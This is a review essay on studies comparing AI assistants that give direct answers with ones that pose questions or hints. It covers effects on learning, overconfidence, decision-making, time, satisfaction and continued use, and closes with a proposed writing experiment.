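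Longer use in schools had clearer effects. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied high-school mathematics in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the study had nearly 1,000 students in three groups. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

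According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the later exam without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. Most of this harm disappeared with GPT Tutor.

With the control group's exam result set at 100, GPT Base students scored 83 and GPT Tutor students about 100. Students who practised with hints did much better than those given answers, but they learned about as much as students who practised without AI. Their strong practice results did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged the two tools by practice scores would have concluded that both helped students learn.

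PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with GPT Base copied flawed answers without understanding them and misjudged how much they had learned. These flawed answers complicate the comparison with GPT Tutor, which withheld solutions but also had help from teachers, so its guidance may have been more accurate. Some of its advantage could come from that accuracy, although students who merely copied more accurate answers would probably not have learned much either.

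In another experiment, people chose how to use the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared those who asked it for answers with those who asked for hints or clarification and those who didn't use it. When the AI was no longer available, the people who had asked for answers solved the fewest problems (65%) and skipped the most. They also did worse than on a test before the experiment, while the other groups did about as well as before or better.

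The comparison with each person's earlier score rules out the simplest objection, that weaker students ask for answers, but not differences in motivation. Someone who mainly wants to finish will ask for answers and also skip hard problems later, whatever the AI does. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of hints, because the researchers decided who got which tool.

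Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to an ordinary chatbot or one of three alternatives. The first alternative explained something and then asked users to explain it back in their own words. The second presented counterarguments and common misconceptions. The third broke the problem into steps and offered hints. Everyone spent several minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins, then wrote an answer for each to show how well they had understood it.

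| | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, concept | Marked 1.90 out of 3; rated their own understanding 4.65 out of 5 |
| Explaining back, concept | Marked 2.36 out of 3; rated their own understanding 4.32 out of 5 |
| Ordinary chatbot, puzzle | Marked 1.40 out of 4 |
| Hints, puzzle | Marked about 45% higher, or roughly 2.0 out of 4 |

The strongest result is that people given hints did better on the puzzle (p = 0.002), though even they averaged only about half marks. The differences in marks on the concept could be due to chance. People who used the ordinary chatbot were very confident that they understood the concept, but their understanding was often incomplete. Those who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding slightly lower but scored higher, which fits the idea that explaining something shows people what they have missed.

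But the alternatives also gave shorter answers than the ordinary chatbot, usually one or two paragraphs, and let people call up quizzes and summaries, which the ordinary chatbot did not. One user of the ordinary chatbot complained of "too many details". A short explanation followed by a quiz might have worked just as well without any hints or questions from the chatbot. People also answered straight after each task, so the marks are weak evidence of what they would remember a month later.

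*Faster Completion, Less Learning* provides evidence on longer-lasting knowledge from ten years of data from an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for ten-year-olds.

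When students were later tested under supervision on the same kinds of problem, their odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have answered a question correctly, about 53% would now. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use AI there too. Take-home tests could therefore make it look as though students were learning more.

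This study can't show whether questions would have prevented the loss, because the data don't record what students asked the AI for. But it suggests that the harm Bastani and colleagues found in one experiment also occurs in ordinary studying, where students can get an answer whenever they want one.

### Time, satisfaction and continued use

Questions don't always take longer than answers. In the BIT trial, the median person needed almost ten minutes with either compulsory chatbot, compared with six minutes without AI. People took 17.5 minutes over a decision with ExtendAI, almost half of it spent writing out their plan, and 8.6 minutes with RecommendAI. They had spent about 18 minutes on the first portfolio, without AI, so RecommendAI may have saved time while ExtendAI did not. Writing out the plan accounts for most of the extra time, so a design that asks for less text should take less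 time. Some of the investors suggested explaining one fund at a time, or sketching a trade and adding a single line of reasoning.

Eleven of the 21 investors preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI, even though ExtendAI was slightly more demanding (57 against 53 on a 100-point workload scale). Several disliked being told what to do before they had formed a view, and one admitted following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". Others wanted new ideas and thought ExtendAI only commented on their own. Participants in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues gave the four chatbots similar ratings for trust, workload and user experience. Neither study had enough people to detect small differences, but the results don't support the idea that most people strongly dislike being asked to think.

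People's behaviour suggests a stronger preference for answers. When participants in the persistence experiment could use AI however they liked, only 27% used it mainly for hints or clarification. In the BIT trial, the completion rate was five percentage points lower with the questioning chatbot than with the compulsory ordinary one, although both took the same time. More than 1,200 people started in each group, so a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

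Park and colleagues also observed people who used an assistant voluntarily. In the first eight days after the researchers opened Gradschool.chat, 173 people had 223 conversations with its chatbots about professors they might want to work with. The interface prompted users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every three messages, and 116 of the 179 ratings (65%) were positive. The site had no version that simply answered questions, so we can't tell whether people would have preferred one.

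Users talked about their own work in 73 conversations, sending an average of six messages in each. In the other 150, they typically asked around three questions about the professor and left. Park and colleagues conclude that people find the assistant more helpful once they adapt to being questioned. But people who were already thinking about a research project had more to say and more to gain, so their interest may explain both the longer conversations and the better ratings.

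Some users tried to get a verdict from the chatbot. One asked it to rate how likely the professor would be to want to work with them, from very unlikely to very likely, and it declined. Others valued the questions. A graduate student told the researchers that the chatbot had found connections between their work and the professor's, and that they had taken screenshots to think about later. This student was one of seven users interviewed, and the researchers invited people to interviews only after their eighth message, so the least satisfied users had already left.

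None of this shows whether people would keep using an assistant that asks questions. The 173 users averaged 1.3 conversations over eight days, and some of those were with a second professor's chatbot. A useful test would give people both kinds of assistant for a few months and record which one they open, for which decisions, and whether they switch to the one that gives answers when they are busy.

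### The question or the information with it

The results look different depending on which outcome matters. In the table, "better" and "worse" compare questions or hints with direct answers.

| Outcome | Result for questions or hints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and points of view | Better when they came with information or a lead to follow | Park and colleagues; Yamamoto |
| Spotting flawed arguments | Better, with an AI that was always right | Danry and colleagues |
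| Spreading an investment | No clear difference | Reicherts and colleagues |
| Everyday judgements | Worse on anchoring and outcome bias, better on the decoy, unclear on sunk costs | BIT |
| Later performance without AI | Better in school mathematics; no difference after a few minutes' use | Bastani and colleagues; BIT |
| Time | Between no longer and twice as long | BIT; Reicherts and colleagues |
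| Satisfaction | About even | Reicherts and colleagues; Eleftheriou and colleagues |
| Continued use | Slightly fewer people finish; no long-term evidence | BIT |

Questions are most clearly better than suggestions when people will later have to work without the AI, and most clearly worse when the AI knows the answer and the person only needs to get it right once. For choices that depend on a person's values, like the nurse's job offer, the experiments only count reasons or measure feelings, so they don't show whether questions would help her choose better.

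General questions seem to do little by themselves. Park and colleagues' questions-only chatbot drew out no more reasons than an empty box, and BIT's chatbot, which used a stock of all-purpose questions, barely changed four of the five judgements. The more successful questions contained something specific. Danry and colleagues' questions pointed to the weak step in an argument, and informed inquiry gave people information about work and family life before asking about their own.

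If much of the benefit of questions comes from the information they contain, they should help least when people already have that information. A small study supports this. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists software that predicts how well treatments for back pain will work. The researchers had added questions, such as when and where on the spine a patient had previously had surgery. The specialists mostly didn't find the questions useful for their own thinking, because they already considered such things or thought them unimportant.

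They could imagine the questions helping a tired doctor at the end of the day, or a novice who might otherwise accept the software's prediction. For example, the software treats earlier surgery as a reason against another operation, but a doctor may consider surgery from 20 years ago negligible. They thought that a good question should raise something a doctor wouldn't normally consider, and that the doctor should be able to answer it and act on the answer.

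Giving people information without asking them questions can also improve their own judgement. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that predict the answer a person is likely to give and show how the AI's reasoning differs from it. Compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's answer, these improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. An assistant can therefore teach people while giving them an answer, if it explains the mistake they were likely to make.

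Leaving out the recommendation may help even if the assistant asks no questions. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment with pilots in which Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps throughout a decision without proposing a solution. The pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and over-relied on it less, and they decided faster when they had both. Some of the benefit people attribute to questions may come from getting relevant facts early and the recommendation later, or not at all.

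There is still some evidence that asking a question itself helps. Danry and colleagues based their explanations and questions on the same assessment, and the questions worked better. In Yamamoto's study, users who were told only that other opinions existed went looking for them, while users who were given summaries of those opinions searched no more than usual. A question or hint may lead people to do something with information they would otherwise only read.

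Questions that include information can also include mistakes. Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions from the treatment software's predictions, and a few of the questions mentioned details, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A doctor who reads "haemoglobin is low" can look it up and find it missing, but one who reads "Would you still operate, given the low haemoglobin?" may start weighing up the operation without checking the figure. Testing this would require an experiment that gives one group a false fact in a statement and another group the same false fact in a question.

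A writing experiment could separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of the information in it. Researchers could give one group of writers three relevant points as statements, a second group the same points as questions of the same length, and a third group general questions that contain no points. A fourth group would write alone. Independent readers could judge how well each writer argued, and a week later the writers could say whether their text still expressed their view. Everyone would then write on a new topic without AI, to show whether any of the help had taught them to think of such points themselves.
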